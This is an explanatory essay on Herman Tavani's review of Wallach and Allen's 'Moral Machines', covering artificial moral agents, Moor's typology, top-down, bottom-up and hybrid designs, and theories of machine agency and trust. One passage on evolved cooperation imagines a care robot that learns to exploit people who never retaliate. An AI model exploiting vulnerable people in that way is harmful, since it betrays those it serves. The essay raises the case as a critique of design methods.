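# Herman Tavani's review essay on Wallach and Allen's "Moral Machines"

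## What is the essay, and what book does it review?

*Can we Develop Artificial Agents Capable of Making Good Moral Decisions?* is a review essay by the philosopher Herman Tavani, published in the journal *Minds and Machines* in 2011 (volume 21, number 3, pages 465 to 474). It reviews *Moral Machines: Teaching Robots Right from Wrong* (2009), in which Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen examine how engineers might build computers and robots that take moral considerations into account when choosing what to do. Wallach and Allen call such a machine an artificial moral agent, or AMA. Machine ethics, the study of whether and how machines can be given the capacity to make moral decisions, was a young field in 2009, with few working systems.

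Tavani is an emeritus professor at Rivier University in New Hampshire and a long-standing figure in computer ethics, the branch of applied ethics that deals with information technology. Rivier University's *Professor Herman Tavani's Home Page* lists the textbook *Ethics and Technology*, now in its fifth edition, more than 100 academic publications, and the 2019 Weizenbaum Award for contributions to the field. He has been the book review editor of the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* since 1998.

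Most of the essay is behind the publisher's paywall. The free archive PhilArchive lists it but has no copy or abstract. Readers without a subscription can see four notes and nine references. These and Tavani's other writings are the freely available evidence of his opinion of the book.

### The book and its three questions

When the book came out, Wallach was a lecturer and consultant at Yale University's Interdisciplinary Center for Bioethics and had founded two computer consulting companies. Allen was a philosopher at Indiana University, best known for work on animal behavior and cognition. The two had already made the case for the new field of machine ethics in *Why Machine Ethics?* (2006), a short article with the consultant Iva Smit. A review in Times Higher Education, also titled *Moral Machines*, gives the book's publication date as 20 November 2008, but citations usually give 2009,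 as does the full title of Tavani's essay.

The book covers software as well as the robots mentioned in its subtitle. In *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, Wallach explains that he and Allen coined "(ro)bots" to cover both physical robots and software agents that move around computer networks. The term therefore includes a program that collects personal data from the web and the control software of a power plant. In an interview in the Austrian Ministry of Defence's *Ethical and legal aspects of unmanned systems* (2010), Allen explained the word "artificial" in "artificial moral agent" (AMA) by comparing it with "artificial sweetener", where the engineered product need not be the same thing as its natural counterpart. He left the question of whether AMAs would ever become as capable as biological moral agents to science fiction and futurism.

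Wallach and Allen wanted to frame the discussion in a way that would help engineers with the practical task of design. A review of *Moral Machines* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes the three questions they posed in the book: whether the world needs artificial moral agents (AMAs), whether people want computers making moral decisions, and how engineers and philosophers should proceed to design AMAs.

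On the first question, Wallach and Allen point to the 2003 power blackout in the United States. Software agents and control systems at power plants started shutdown procedures, leaving people almost no time to intervene. The software's actions affected a great many people, though no one had set out to hand a moral decision to a computer.

The argument rests on complexity as well as speed. Allen and colleagues point out that hundreds of engineers may contribute to one machine, and that different companies and teams design its components. As a result, sometimes no single person or group fully understands how the finished system will respond to new inputs. In conventional safety engineering, designers anticipate situations and program a suitable response to each. Wallach and Allen conclude that when designers cannot anticipate a situation, the machine itself needs some way to evaluate its options.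 They expected this need to become urgent soon. In *Moral Machines*, a 2009 review for the magazine *Philosophy Now*, Beavers quotes their prediction that "within the next few years" a computer system acting without human oversight would cause a catastrophe.

In a more ordinary case, Allen drove from Texas to California without using a particular credit card. When he tried to buy fuel with it near the Pacific coast, the card company's computer flagged the purchase as suspicious and blocked the card. A phone call to a human agent solved the problem. Allen and colleagues concede that a refused tank of fuel is of little moral importance, but they ask how people would feel if an automated medical system refused a relative a life-saving operation.

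AMAs may not be the only remedy. If designers cannot predict what a machine will do, they could also keep it out of situations where it might do harm. Wallach accepts that either developers build moral decision-making into autonomous systems, or society must stop these systems from spreading into more and more activities, including weapons and care of the elderly. The case for AMAs is therefore conditional, and it is strongest for someone who thinks increasingly autonomous machines are coming anyway, as Allen and colleagues did in 2006.

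The second question is whether people will accept AMAs even if they are needed, and driverless trains show why they might not. London Underground first tested such trains in April 1964. Engineers said they were safer than trains with human drivers, but many passengers did not believe this, and rail workers feared for their jobs. Four decades later, computers were driving Central Line trains through the stations, but a human driver was still in the cab. Allen and colleagues thought a good safety record would reduce some of this resistance. They were also sure that most passengers would still believe that no program could handle some emergencies and would prefer human judgment in them, and that some of these emergencies would require ethical judgment.

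Wallach and Allen give most of their space to the third question. The University of Southern Indiana library's catalogue lists twelve chapters, and the first four deal with why machine morality matters, what it would mean to engineer it, whether humanity wants it and whether (ro)bots can really be moral. The next seven are about design and cover top-down approaches, which start from an ethical theory or a set of rules, bottom-up approaches, which rely on learning or simulated evolution, and ways of merging the two. Only the last chapter covers dangers, rights and responsibilities. Wallach (2010) read from that chapter to an audience interested in the legal status of future machines, and described the questions of whether (ro)bots could be liable for damage or deserve rights as "futuristic compared to the aims of this book."

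### Autonomy and ethical sensitivity

In their second chapter, Wallach and Allen place machines on two scales. The first is autonomy, by which they mean independence from direct human oversight. The second is sensitivity to ethical considerations, or how far a machine can detect the morally relevant features of a situation and adjust its behavior to them. The second scale is useful in practice because one can compare machines on it without first settling what moral agency is or which ethical theory is correct.

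Wallach and Allen call the low end of both scales operational morality, where the machine's good behavior comes entirely from values its designers built in. According to Wallach's *The Conscience Of The Machine*, this is enough as long as the designers can foresee every situation the machine will meet and decide in advance what it should do. Once they can no longer predict how it will behave with new inputs, it needs functional morality, which is the machine's own ability to assess and respond to moral features of its situation. The term doesn't imply that the machine is conscious.

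If engineers program a driverless train never to leave a station with its doors open, that is operational morality, because the engineers saw the danger and dealt with it themselves. Allen and colleagues imagine a harder case, in which a train is out of control, with five railroad workers on one track and a child on the other. To take into account who is on each track, the system would have to represent that difference and use it to choose between them. This would be a modest form of functional morality. The driverless trains of 2006 lacked this ability, and Allen and colleagues called them "ethically oblivious."

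A machine can have high autonomy but little sensitivity to ethical values, or the reverse. An autopilot flies an aircraft for long periods with little human input and is only slightly sensitive to ethical values, but Wallach and Allen still credit it with some functional morality. A program that advised doctors on ethical dilemmas and left every decision to them would have considerable sensitivity and hardly any autonomy. Functional morality therefore covers a wide range of machines, and we learn fairly little from knowing that a machine has it about how well it would handle a difficult choice.

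Wallach and Allen worried that machines were gaining autonomy without a matching gain in ethical sensitivity. The book's abstract describes the software in autonomous systems of the time as "ethically blind" because its decisions involved no explicit moral reasoning. Such systems can need functional morality well before anyone knows how to provide it.

Full moral agency lies at the top of both scales. Adult human beings have it, and Wallach and Allen discuss consciousness, understanding and free will as its components. They did not expect machines to acquire these soon. But according to Beavers, they held that only the "functional equivalence of behavior" can matter for the practical purpose of designing AMAs, and that evolution may not be the only way to produce moral agents. The passage that Wallach read aloud compares AMAs to chess programs, which win tournaments although nobody gives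 them credit. An AMA might likewise succeed at its task even if no one could ever hold it responsible.

This position lets people who disagree about the nature of minds work on the same engineering problem. Allen, Wallach and Smit, for example, reported in 2006 that they disagreed about whether a computer with the right program could properly be said to have a mind. They proposed to postpone the question of whether a machine can be genuinely ethical, and to look for ways of getting artificial agents to act as if they were moral agents. As a result, the word "moral" means less in "artificial moral agent" than it does when applied to a person.

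### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

Wallach and Allen borrowed part of their account from James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College and a pioneer of computer ethics. Tavani also cites Moor's *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics* (2006), and later based a theory of trust in machines on it. Moor's paper came out in the same issue of *IEEE Intelligent Systems* as the article by Allen, Wallach and Smit. Tavani and Moor also had professional ties. Tavani was once a visiting scholar at Dartmouth, and Moor was editing *Minds and Machines* in 2009, two years before the essay appeared there.

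Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, distinguishes the following kinds of agent.

- **Ethical-impact agents** have actions with ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. Moor's example is the robotic camel jockey in Qatar, which reduced the exploitation of children as riders.
- **Implicit ethical agents** have ethical considerations built into their design, usually for safety or security. A cash machine must pay out the right amount, and it checks that the customer has the funds.
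- **Explicit ethical agents** can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out what to do, even when principles conflict. For an example Moor had to turn to fiction, to Isaac Asimov's robots, which consult three laws of conduct before they act.
- **Full ethical agents** also make ethical judgments, and in many cases can justify them, but have in addition the features people usually attribute to one another, such as consciousness, intentionality and free will. Normal adult humans are the main example.

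The important step for machine ethics is from implicit to explicit agents. Moor describes it as the difference between acting according to ethics and acting from ethics. A cash machine that pays out correctly does what honesty requires, but nothing in its processing refers to honesty. An explicit agent would have general principles, or something that worked like them, and would adjust them to each case.

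"Ethical" here names a type of agent and doesn't always imply approval. Moor points out that a computer infected with a virus that makes it send spam is an implicit *unethical* agent, unlike the cash machine, which has good behavior built in. An agent can also go from ethical to unethical without any change to its code. Moor imagines a program that compares dates using only the last two digits of the year, which had good effects until 2000 and bad ones afterwards.

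One agent can belong to several of the four kinds, and Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allows that implicit and explicit agents may in some cases differ only in degree. This matters when comparing Moor's list with Wallach and Allen's scales, as Tavani does in a note on the autopilot, because the two schemes can classify a device near the boundary differently.

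Moor recommended that research aim for explicit ethical agents. He thought full ethical agents were too ambitious, at least for now, and might never exist, but that stopping at implicit agents was "to be content with too little." Wallach and Allen's functional morality covers much of the same middle ground, between a machine whose designers have done all the moral thinking and one that could answer for its own conduct.

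## How would top-down and bottom-up approaches give a machine morals?

Wallach and Allen think neither top-down rules nor bottom-up learning will be enough to give a machine functional morality. They favor a hybrid approach that combines explicit principles with learned dispositions.

### Programming an ethical theory

Top-down designs are easy to inspect. Allen points out in *Morality and Artificial Intelligence* that their ethical commitments are explicit in the rules, which can also be used to explain a decision afterwards. But it is difficult to find an ethical theory that a computer can follow.

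Utilitarianism looks promising because it already has the form of a calculation, in which the right act is the one that produces the greatest total welfare. A utilitarian program would list the available acts, predict the possible outcomes of each, and estimate the total welfare in each outcome. It would then weight each total by the outcome's probability, add up the results for each act, and choose the act with the highest sum.

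Suppose a machine can choose between 10 acts, each act has 5 possible outcomes, and the machine looks 3 steps ahead. Each step multiplies the number of branches by 50, which makes 50 × 50 × 50 = 125,000 branches. If each branch affects 100 people, the machine must estimate welfare 12.5 million times. Looking one more step ahead raises the number to 625 million.

Producing the 12.5 million numbers is harder than adding them up, which a computer can do very quickly. Each number has to describe how a particular person would fare in a particular future. Wallach notes that the computer would need extensive knowledge of the world, human psychology and the effects of actions. The calculation also has no natural stopping point, so the example's limit of three steps is arbitrary. Any action has what Allen and colleagues call "essentially limitless consequences," a problem Allen calls a "computational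 black hole."

A utilitarian could reply that a machine should use rough estimates, as people do. That would make the program feasible, but its designers would have to decide which consequences the machine may ignore, which is partly a moral decision. Better estimates also wouldn't remove every objection to utilitarianism. In *6 Ways to Build Robots that Will Not Harm Humans* (2008), a post on their blog Moral Machines, Wallach and Allen observe that someone might sacrifice one life to save five, yet a doctor would not kill a healthy person in the waiting room to provide organs for five patients.

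Kant's categorical imperative requires a different kind of computation. Under its first formulation, people should act only on a maxim that they could will everyone to follow. A maxim is the principle behind an act, such as "when I need money, I will borrow it and falsely promise to pay it back." If everyone acted on that maxim, nobody would believe such promises, and the maxim would be self-defeating. In *Deontological Machine Ethics* (2005), the philosopher Thomas Powers proposes automating this test with a program that checks a maxim for consistency and classifies the act as forbidden, permissible or obligatory, perhaps with the help of additional rules. In *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (2011), he argues that this kind of theory suits machines because rules are computationally tractable.

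The consistency check may be tractable, but the machine first needs a maxim to check. A person who lies to protect a friend from an attacker could be acting on "lie when it is convenient" or on "lie to save a life", and the result may depend on which one the program receives. The machine also needs to know how people react in order to work out what would happen if everyone acted the same way. In *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making*, Wallach, Franklin and Allen find some version of this problem in every top-down theory. They call it the frame problem, because the machine needs a great deal of background knowledge and cannot easily tell whether it has enough information to decide.

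Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics seem easier to program. A robot must not harm a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey humans unless this conflicts with the first law, and it must protect itself unless this conflicts with either of the first two. The ranking settles conflicts between laws but not conflicts within a single law, such as when two people give a robot contradictory orders. The robot also needs knowledge that the laws don't contain. Wallach and Allen ask how it would know that a surgeon holding a knife over a patient was not about to hurt the patient.

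Asimov later added a "Zeroth" law, which put the safety of humanity above the other three. Wallach (2007) writes in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots* that this did not remove the dilemmas. He cites Roger Clarke's suggestion that an engineer who had read the stories might well give up on rules as a way to build moral robots. Wallach and Allen were less pessimistic in their 2008 post. They rated the chances of both fixed rules and a single overriding principle as "moderate", and thought rules could restrict robots that work in very limited contexts.

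Wallach and Allen conclude in *Moral Machines* that "top-down ethical theorizing is computationally unworkable for real-time decisions." They also doubt that anyone can reduce ethics to one consistent principle or set of laws, because people's intuitions about right and wrong are so complex. A faster computer might help with the first problem but not the second. Allen and colleagues had already argued in 2006 that computational limits also pose a problem for moral philosophy, because it is unclear how a theory too demanding to run as a program can be a sufficient guide for human beings.

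### A program for the trolley problem

Peter Danielson, the philosopher who reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, thought that engineers had already made more progress than this verdict suggests. He cited two computer scientists, Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya, who had programmed the principle of double effect. This principle permits harm that is a foreseen side effect of achieving a greater good, but not harm to someone as the means of achieving it.

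Pereira and Saptawijaya (2007), in *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic*, tested their program on six versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone acts in a way that kills one. For each version, they wrote down the facts, the options and each option's chain of consequences. The program works out how every option ends and discards any option that saves the five through an intentional killing. If more than one option is left, it chooses the one with the fewest deaths.

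| Case | What saves the five | Most people's judgment | Program's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | A switch diverts the trolley to a side track where a man is standing | Permissible | Throw the switch |
| Footbridge | A push sends a man off a bridge, and his body stops the trolley | Impermissible | Don't push him |
| Loop track | A switch diverts the trolley into a man, whose body slows it | Impermissible | Don't divert it into him |
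| Man in front | A switch diverts the trolley into a heavy object with a man in front of it | Permissible | Throw the switch |
| Drop man | A switch drops a man from a bridge, and his body stops the trolley | Impermissible | Don't throw the switch |
| Collapse bridge | A switch brings down a bridge with a man on it, and the bridge stops the trolley | Permissible | Throw the switch |

The program's choices match the judgments that most people gave in surveys. The loop track and man-in-front cases are useful to compare because in both, someone throws a switch and a man on a side track dies, but only the loop track plan relies on his body to slow the trolley. When Pereira and Saptawijaya added a rock to the footbridge case, the program chose to push the rock.

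Danielson argued that this work undercuts Wallach and Allen's doubts about top-down design. They took the trolley cases as evidence that human responses are complex, while Pereira and Saptawijaya started from research in which people from very different backgrounds gave much the same answers. The program can also explain its choices in terms people understand. Danielson added that the concrete rules Wallach and Allen examine in their top-down chapter are Asimov's, which lack this kind of ethical rationale.

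The objection is partly right. Pereira and Saptawijaya showed that a computer can apply a recognized moral principle and get the expected answers, so it's wrong to say that no moral principle can run on a computer. But they modeled each case separately and labeled the killings themselves, marking the death in the bystander case as unintentional and the death in the footbridge case as intentional. Telling the two apart is often the hardest part of applying double effect. A machine in a real emergency would have to model the case and label the death itself, in the time available. Double effect also covers only a small part of ethics, and doesn't cover, for example, when to keep a promise.

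The closest thing to a reply from Wallach and Allen seems to be a short notice on their blog, *More on Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic* (2009). It links to the papers and describes the system neutrally, but doesn't discuss top-down design. Their 2008 post had allowed that such a program could succeed within a very limited context, so they could have accepted this one as that kind of success. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord continued the work on double effect in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017), using a first-order modal logic to formalize increasingly strong versions of the principle.

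### Letting a machine learn or evolve its morals

Bottom-up designers don't need to state a moral theory in advance. According to Wallach, any goal in these designs is more like an ideal that the system has to discover. In simulated evolution, programmers create a population of simple programs and score each one on how well it does in some environment. They copy the high scorers with small random changes and repeat the process over many generations. Wallach cites studies by Danielson, an early researcher in this area, of how social values emerge among artificial life forms.

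The prisoner's dilemma, a standard game for studying cooperation, illustrates what such a process can produce. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 point each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other player gets nothing. Suppose they play 10 rounds. A player using the tit-for-tat strategy cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

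Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout and score 30 each, while two constant defectors score 10 each. When a defector meets tit-for-tat, the defector wins the first round 5 to 0 and both players get 1 point in each of the other nine rounds, for a final score of 14 to 9. Tit-for-tat loses that match, but it can do better across a population. If half the players use each strategy and meet at random, tit-for-tat averages 19.5 points and constant defection averages 12. In a large population, tit-for-tat has the higher average as long as more than one player in 17 uses it.

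A programmer who copied the high scorers would therefore usually end up with cooperative players without writing a rule about fairness. This is the appeal of the bottom-up approach, and it fits the theory Wallach reports that natural selection may have favored cooperation and fairness. But the players cooperate because cooperating earns them more points, and small changes in the game alter the result. A player who cooperates with tit-for-tat for nine rounds and defects in the last scores 32, compared with 30 for cooperating in all ten. Against someone who always cooperates, a constant defector scores 50 and tit-for-tat only 30. A care robot that evolved among partners who never retaliate could learn to exploit the people who most need its protection.

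The score also leaves out everyone who isn't playing. Two companies that agree to keep prices high are cooperating, but their customers pay more. A designer could add the customers' losses to the score, but would then be deciding in advance what matters morally, as a top-down designer does. Wallach acknowledges a version of this problem when he writes that it is unclear what the goal for an evolving AMA should be, or how to define it usefully. He and Allen also warn in the book that moral capacities evolved in a virtual environment may not work well in the physical world.

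Engineers could also train a single machine instead of evolving a population. It would try courses of action, receive rewards for praiseworthy ones, and perhaps pass through stages like those the psychologists Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg described in children. Engineers might then be able to copy the trained machine's software into others. In their 2008 post, Wallach and Allen called this strategy "promising", though they thought it needed a few technological breakthroughs.

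Allen says that learning systems, unlike rules, can generalize to new situations from limited information. But once such a system becomes complex enough, people often can't tell why it produced a particular result. Allen and colleagues also point out that moral education is unreliable even for humans, and that training may not be any more reliable for machines.

### Why Wallach and Allen favor a hybrid

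In the introduction to their book, Wallach and Allen call the original distinction between top-down and bottom-up "too simplistic." One project they discussed was already hard to classify as either: MedEthEx, Susan and Michael Anderson's program for giving advice on medical ethics. In November 2008, the Andersons complained on the Moral Machines blog that the book misrepresented their program. Wallach and Allen had objected that principles such as respect for a patient's autonomy can conflict with others. The Andersons replied that they treat the principles as prima facie duties because of such conflicts, so each duty holds unless a stronger one outweighs it.

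The Andersons argued that a machine needs a further principle to decide which duty is stronger, and that such principles can come from cases on which ethicists agree. For example, if a competent adult refuses a treatment, autonomy comes first, but if the patient is incompetent, the duties to help and to avoid harm become stronger. The Andersons' program used machine learning, and they described their current approach as far from top-down. The approach works only where ethicists agree, and the Andersons thought it unwise to let machines deal with people in areas without such agreement.

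Wallach and Allen's hybrid combines fast reactions with slower review. Allen describes a trained, reactive layer that gives the machine basically sound responses to moral situations. He thinks rules alone could not do this, because recognizing when a rule may or must be broken takes sensitivity to context. "Never borrow a tool without asking," for example, is usually right, but breaking it is sometimes acceptable or even obligatory. The machine uses explicit principles to evaluate what it has done. It may learn only much later that it violated someone's rights, and it should then retrain its reactions or revise its principles.

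Wallach and Allen link virtue ethics to a design that combines both approaches. Virtue ethics goes back to Aristotle and emphasizes character over rules. People can describe a virtue such as honesty explicitly, which makes it partly top-down, but they acquire it through practice and experience, which is bottom-up. An honest person doesn't usually work out from a theory whether to tell the truth. A machine with well-trained dispositions could likewise avoid much of the calculation that makes utilitarianism unworkable. But engineers can't learn from virtue ethics which training will produce honesty in a machine, and Wallach and Allen concede that virtues are hard even for humans to develop.

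Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, planned to give battlefield robots an "ethical governor" that checks an action immediately before the robot carries it out, and an "ethical adaptor" that updates the robot's constraints after a violation. Allen considers his hybrid closer to the adaptor. The main difference is that Arkin treats rules such as the Geneva Conventions as known and fixed, while Allen wants the machine to be able to revise its principles. This makes Allen's machine more flexible but harder to trust, because it might revise them badly. Allen admits that giving a machine this much ability to evaluate itself may take the project into science fiction.

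### Emotions and a human-like mind

Wallach and Allen also doubt that reasoning and learned habits are enough. They add emotions, social skills, a body situated in its environment, and a theory of mind, which is the ability to recognize that others have beliefs and desires. They call these supra-rational faculties. One reason for including them is that they supply information. Allen argues that if a robot's action makes someone angry or sad, the robot should reconsider the action, though not necessarily change it. The robot must therefore be able to detect such reactions.

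How much emotional intelligence a machine needs depends on its job. Wallach thinks a financial system could calculate net welfare without any, but a care robot must be able to recognize the emotions of the people around it. It is less clear whether the robot needs emotions of its own. Emotional displays are also risky because a robot that looks sad when its user is sad may lead the user to believe it has more empathy than it does.

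Some philosophers object that this confuses the ethics people have with the ethics they should have. The Stoics thought emotions interfered with good judgment, and a machine free of fear and prejudice might seem to have an advantage over humans. Allen and colleagues reply that it would be premature to exclude psychology, because the right feelings may be essential to normal moral development. They think only trying to build artificial moral agents will show how close a machine can come to ethical behavior without feelings.

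This is also why Wallach and Allen look to human cognition for a model. The human mind is the only available model of general moral decision making, though they see nothing wrong with using architectures like Arkin's, which owe little to human psychology, to get a job done. Wallach and colleagues' more detailed proposal starts from LIDA, a computer model of human cognition that Stan Franklin's team at the University of Memphis developed. LIDA implements global workspace theory, according to which many specialized processes in the brain compete for attention and the winner's contents go out to all the others.

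LIDA selects an action in every cognitive cycle, perhaps five to ten times a second. A quick moral reaction could take a single cycle, while a difficult dilemma would take many. Feelings, rules and virtues could all influence the choice. Wallach and colleagues accept that the resulting agent might be neither a perfect utilitarian nor a perfect Kantian. To avoid endless calculation, they want it to consider as much ethically relevant information as it can in the time available. LIDA was only a plan for a moral machine, and they acknowledged that no existing computer system could make sophisticated moral decisions.

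## Can machines make good moral decisions, and what does Tavani question?

Wallach and Allen credit the autopilot with some functional morality. Tavani points out in a note that under Moor's scheme it would be an implicit ethical agent, in the same class as a cash machine. He doesn't argue for either description in the note.

The difference matters because it determines whether a machine must handle ethical information to have any morality of its own. Suppose engineers limit how steeply an autopilot can bank so that it doesn't throw passengers about. The autopilot keeps to the limit, but nothing in its program represents a passenger or an injury. If someone on board had a heart attack and a steeper turn would get the plane to a hospital sooner, the autopilot couldn't treat this as a reason to turn more steeply. In Moor's terms, it acts according to ethics but not from ethics. If this is enough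 for functional morality, machines already had some in 2009, and having it is little evidence that a machine can make moral decisions. If functional morality requires a machine to assess the moral features of its situation, the autopilot shouldn't qualify.

Wallach and Allen could reply that ethical sensitivity is a scale, with today's autopilots at the low end. An autopilot that weighed the risk of injury against a patient's need for a hospital would be further up. Moor also allows that implicit and explicit agents may differ only in degree, so the disagreement over today's autopilots may be largely about wording. But Moor's distinction gives engineers a clearer target than "some functional morality" does.

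Tavani later favored Moor's scheme. Writing about robot rights in 2018, he praised its explicit criteria for four degrees of ethical impact, and he tied those degrees to four levels of autonomy. His own autopilot example counts against that link. An autopilot can fly for hours without help and still rank low in Moor's scheme, because Moor sorts agents mainly by the part ethics plays in their behavior. Wallach and Allen describe this case better because they put autonomy and ethical sensitivity on separate scales.

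### Does a good decision need a moral agent?

Tavani's main complaint about the book, which also appears in his 2018 paper, is that Wallach and Allen seem more concerned with whether artificial agents can make good moral decisions than with whether they can be genuine moral agents. The 2018 paper refers readers to his earlier critique of the book, presumably the 2011 essay. Wallach and Allen thought that the question of genuine agency distracted from designing machines that behave well in morally difficult situations. Tavani calls it an important philosophical question and gives Moor's work as an example of how to address it. But Moor only partly supports Tavani's position, since he calls the possibility of full ethical agents "a wonderful and speculative topic" and thinks robot ethics can make progress without settling it.

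Whether Tavani's complaint damages the book depends on whether a machine could decide well without being a genuine moral agent. His essay cites several philosophers and a computer scientist whose work bears on this question, but citing them doesn't show that he agrees. In a paper on trust from the same year, he and the philosopher Jeff Buechner mentioned the dispute over moral agency but declined to address it. They said only that they agreed with Moor that artificial agents can have an ethical impact at four levels, even if they are not full moral agents.

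In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J.W. Sanders give the least demanding criteria for moral agency. An agent must be interactive (it changes state in response to a stimulus), autonomous (it can change state without a stimulus), and adaptable (it can change the rules by which it changes state). For example, a heating controller in an elderly person's apartment is interactive if it turns on the heat when the room gets cold, autonomous if it also changes state on its own timer, and adaptable if it revises its rules after learning when the tenant is at home.

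Floridi and Sanders judge whether such an agent is good or evil by setting a threshold on its observable features. If the threshold here is an indoor temperature of 18°C, the controller is good as long as all its actions stay within that limit, and evil if any violates it. It needs no feelings, free will or mental states to count as either. They call this "mind-less morality" and separate it from responsibility, so they can call the controller evil without holding it responsible.

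Their verdict depends on the level of abstraction, which is the set of features an observer chooses to consider. The tenant sees a controller that changes its own rules, while its programmer may see one fixed procedure for turning data into schedules. In *The Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, Frances Grodzinsky, Keith Miller and Marty Wolf use this difference to argue against Floridi and Sanders. They say that if the table controlling an agent cannot be modified from the designer's point of view, the agent is not a moral agent and its designer is fully responsible for what it does.

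Floridi and Sanders's criteria offer little support for functional morality, even though the two seem to agree with Wallach and Allen. The heating controller could meet all three criteria without being able to detect that cold is dangerous to an old person. Someone outside the system has chosen the threshold and decided that it matters morally. Wallach and Allen want the machine itself to detect such things, so an agent that meets Floridi and Sanders's criteria could still be a very poor moral decision maker.

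Kenneth Himma (2009), in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, sets a much stricter standard for moral agency because he starts from accountability. He holds that a moral agent must be able to choose its acts freely and must know right from wrong. Knowing right from wrong requires having concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible" and grasping basic principles, such as not intentionally harming people. The agent must also recognize which facts make a principle relevant and apply the principle correctly in clear cases. Himma thinks it reasonable to suppose that these capacities presuppose consciousness. He adds that praise and punishment make sense only for beings that can experience states such as pride and shame.

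The point about praise and punishment doesn't count against functional morality, because Wallach and Allen don't claim that anyone could blame their machine. The rest of the argument is a more serious objection, because a machine with functional morality also has to recognize and respond to relevant facts. If that requires consciousness, an unconscious machine can't have functional morality either. But Himma's remarks about pride and shame don't establish that it does. Pereira and Saptawijaya's program applied the principle of double effect to trolley cases without being conscious, though its programmers had picked out the relevant facts for it.

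Jen Semler (2025) attributes to Himma the view that deliberation and understanding require consciousness. If that view is right, a machine might fail in cases its designers did not foresee, because it wouldn't understand why an injury matters. That would be a serious problem for Wallach and Allen, but engineers could test for such failures without first settling whether to call the machine a "moral agent".

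In *Computer Systems*, Deborah Johnson (2006) reaches a similar verdict using the standard philosophical account of action. On this account, an agent's mental states must cause an outward movement that affects someone who can be helped or harmed. These mental states must include an intention to act as well as beliefs and desires. Johnson imagines John and Jack, who have the same beliefs and desires about Mary. John shoots at her and Jack doesn't, because only John forms the intention to shoot, and he forms it freely.

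A computer's internal states can also cause harm, for example by sending a signal that turns off a life-support machine. Johnson accepts that computers meet every condition except the one about mental states. She says they have no free intention to act, so she calls them moral entities but not moral agents. She considers the objection that some computer systems are non-deterministic and might therefore be free, and replies that we can't know whether their behavior is non-deterministic in the way that matters morally for humans. This reply is a weak point because she later concludes that computers can never be independent moral agents, which doesn't follow if we can't know whether their behavior is like ours in this respect.

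Wallach and Allen can accept that computers lack free intentions, since functional morality doesn't require them. Johnson's positive view challenges them more. She argues that computers are never morally neutral, because designers build purposes into them and users carry those purposes out. If a landmine kills a child many years after a battle, with nobody else nearby, the explanation still includes the people who designed it and the soldiers who laid it. She applies the same analysis to a program that looks for vulnerable computers on the internet, infects them with a worm, and learns better techniques as it goes. Its designer and user may no longer know exactly how it works, but to Johnson this means only that they took a risk.

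Wallach and Allen respond to unpredictable machines by asking how a machine could evaluate its own options, while Johnson focuses on the people who built and released it. These responses are compatible, because a designer who expects to share responsibility for a machine has a good reason to make it sensitive to ethical considerations. But Wallach and Allen's two scales measure only the machine. A care robot with high ethical sensitivity would score the same in a ward where no one has time to check its decisions as in a well-staffed one.

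The computer scientist Drew McDermott makes a different objection. Tavani quotes passages from him that Wallach and Allen also quote, and traces them to a 2008 conference paper, *Why Ethics Is a High Hurdle for AI*. McDermott thinks ethical reasoning is very difficult for a program because ethical principles are imprecise and often conflict. But he thinks even a program that reasoned well would not be making ethical decisions unless it knew what it is like for its own interests to conflict with what ethics requires. For example, someone who finds a wallet full of cash may be tempted to keep it, while a robot that returns the wallet has no temptation to resist.

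McDermott identifies a real difference between people and machines, but a good moral decision doesn't always involve temptation. A nurse choosing which of two patients to treat first may have nothing to gain either way, and can still choose well or badly. A machine could face the same choice, and its patients would care more about whether it identified who was in greater danger than whether it had overcome selfish desires. McDermott's objection doesn't refute functional morality as long as Wallach and Allen claim only that the machine decides well, not that it deserves credit.

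### Trusting a machine

Even if a machine decides well, people may wonder whether they can trust something they can't hold responsible. Tavani's essay cites a model of trust that he and Buechner proposed in 2011, which applies to software as well as people. The model relies on a distinction between predicting that someone will do something and trusting them to do it.

Buechner (2025), in *Some Circumstances Under Which It Is Rational for Human Agents Not to Trust Artificial Agents*, gives the example of Jack, who has done a task every time Jill has asked. If Jill knows nothing else about him, she shouldn't trust him to do it again, because he may have done it only when he felt like it. To trust him, she needs a normative expectation, one that she believes she *should* have of him. Buechner and Tavani took this idea from the philosopher Peter Strawson.

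Buechner (2020), in *A Revision of the Buechner–Tavani Model of Digital Trust*, lists the conditions under which A trusts B in the 2011 model:

- A has a normative expectation that B will do something.
- B is responsible for doing it.
- A is disposed to expect that B will do it responsibly.
- A's expectation can turn out to be mistaken.
- Once these conditions hold, A develops a disposition to trust B.

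The condition about responsibility is the hardest for software to meet. If a payment program fails to send someone's rent, it sounds odd to hold the program responsible. Buechner and Tavani's solution uses philosopher Margaret Urban Walker's idea of default trust. A subway platform is a zone of default trust because passengers, who usually don't know each other, trust one another to leave enough room for safety. Trust becomes diffuse when it extends to an institution. For example, a traveler can resent an airline for its terrible service without resenting any particular employee.

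Buechner and Tavani argue that zones of default trust can include software. A tenant who pays rent online has a normative expectation of a whole system of people and programs, and doesn't need to know which of them will handle the payment. In *Trust: Distinguishing Kinds, Forms and Degrees*, Carr compares this model with his own account of context-based trust and concludes that the two support each other.

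Buechner himself poses the most serious challenge to the model. In 2020 he added a requirement that agents trust themselves before they can trust others. In 2025 he argued that no artificial agent can trust itself, because it has no self and so can't properly understand the words "I" and "me". A payment program might know that the program matching a certain description is responsible for sending the rent, but could not know that *it* is that program. Buechner concludes that artificial agents can't meet the conditions of either version of the model on their own. They can enter trust relations only as surrogates for the human actors in an institution, and when they are not suitable surrogates, it is rational not to trust them.

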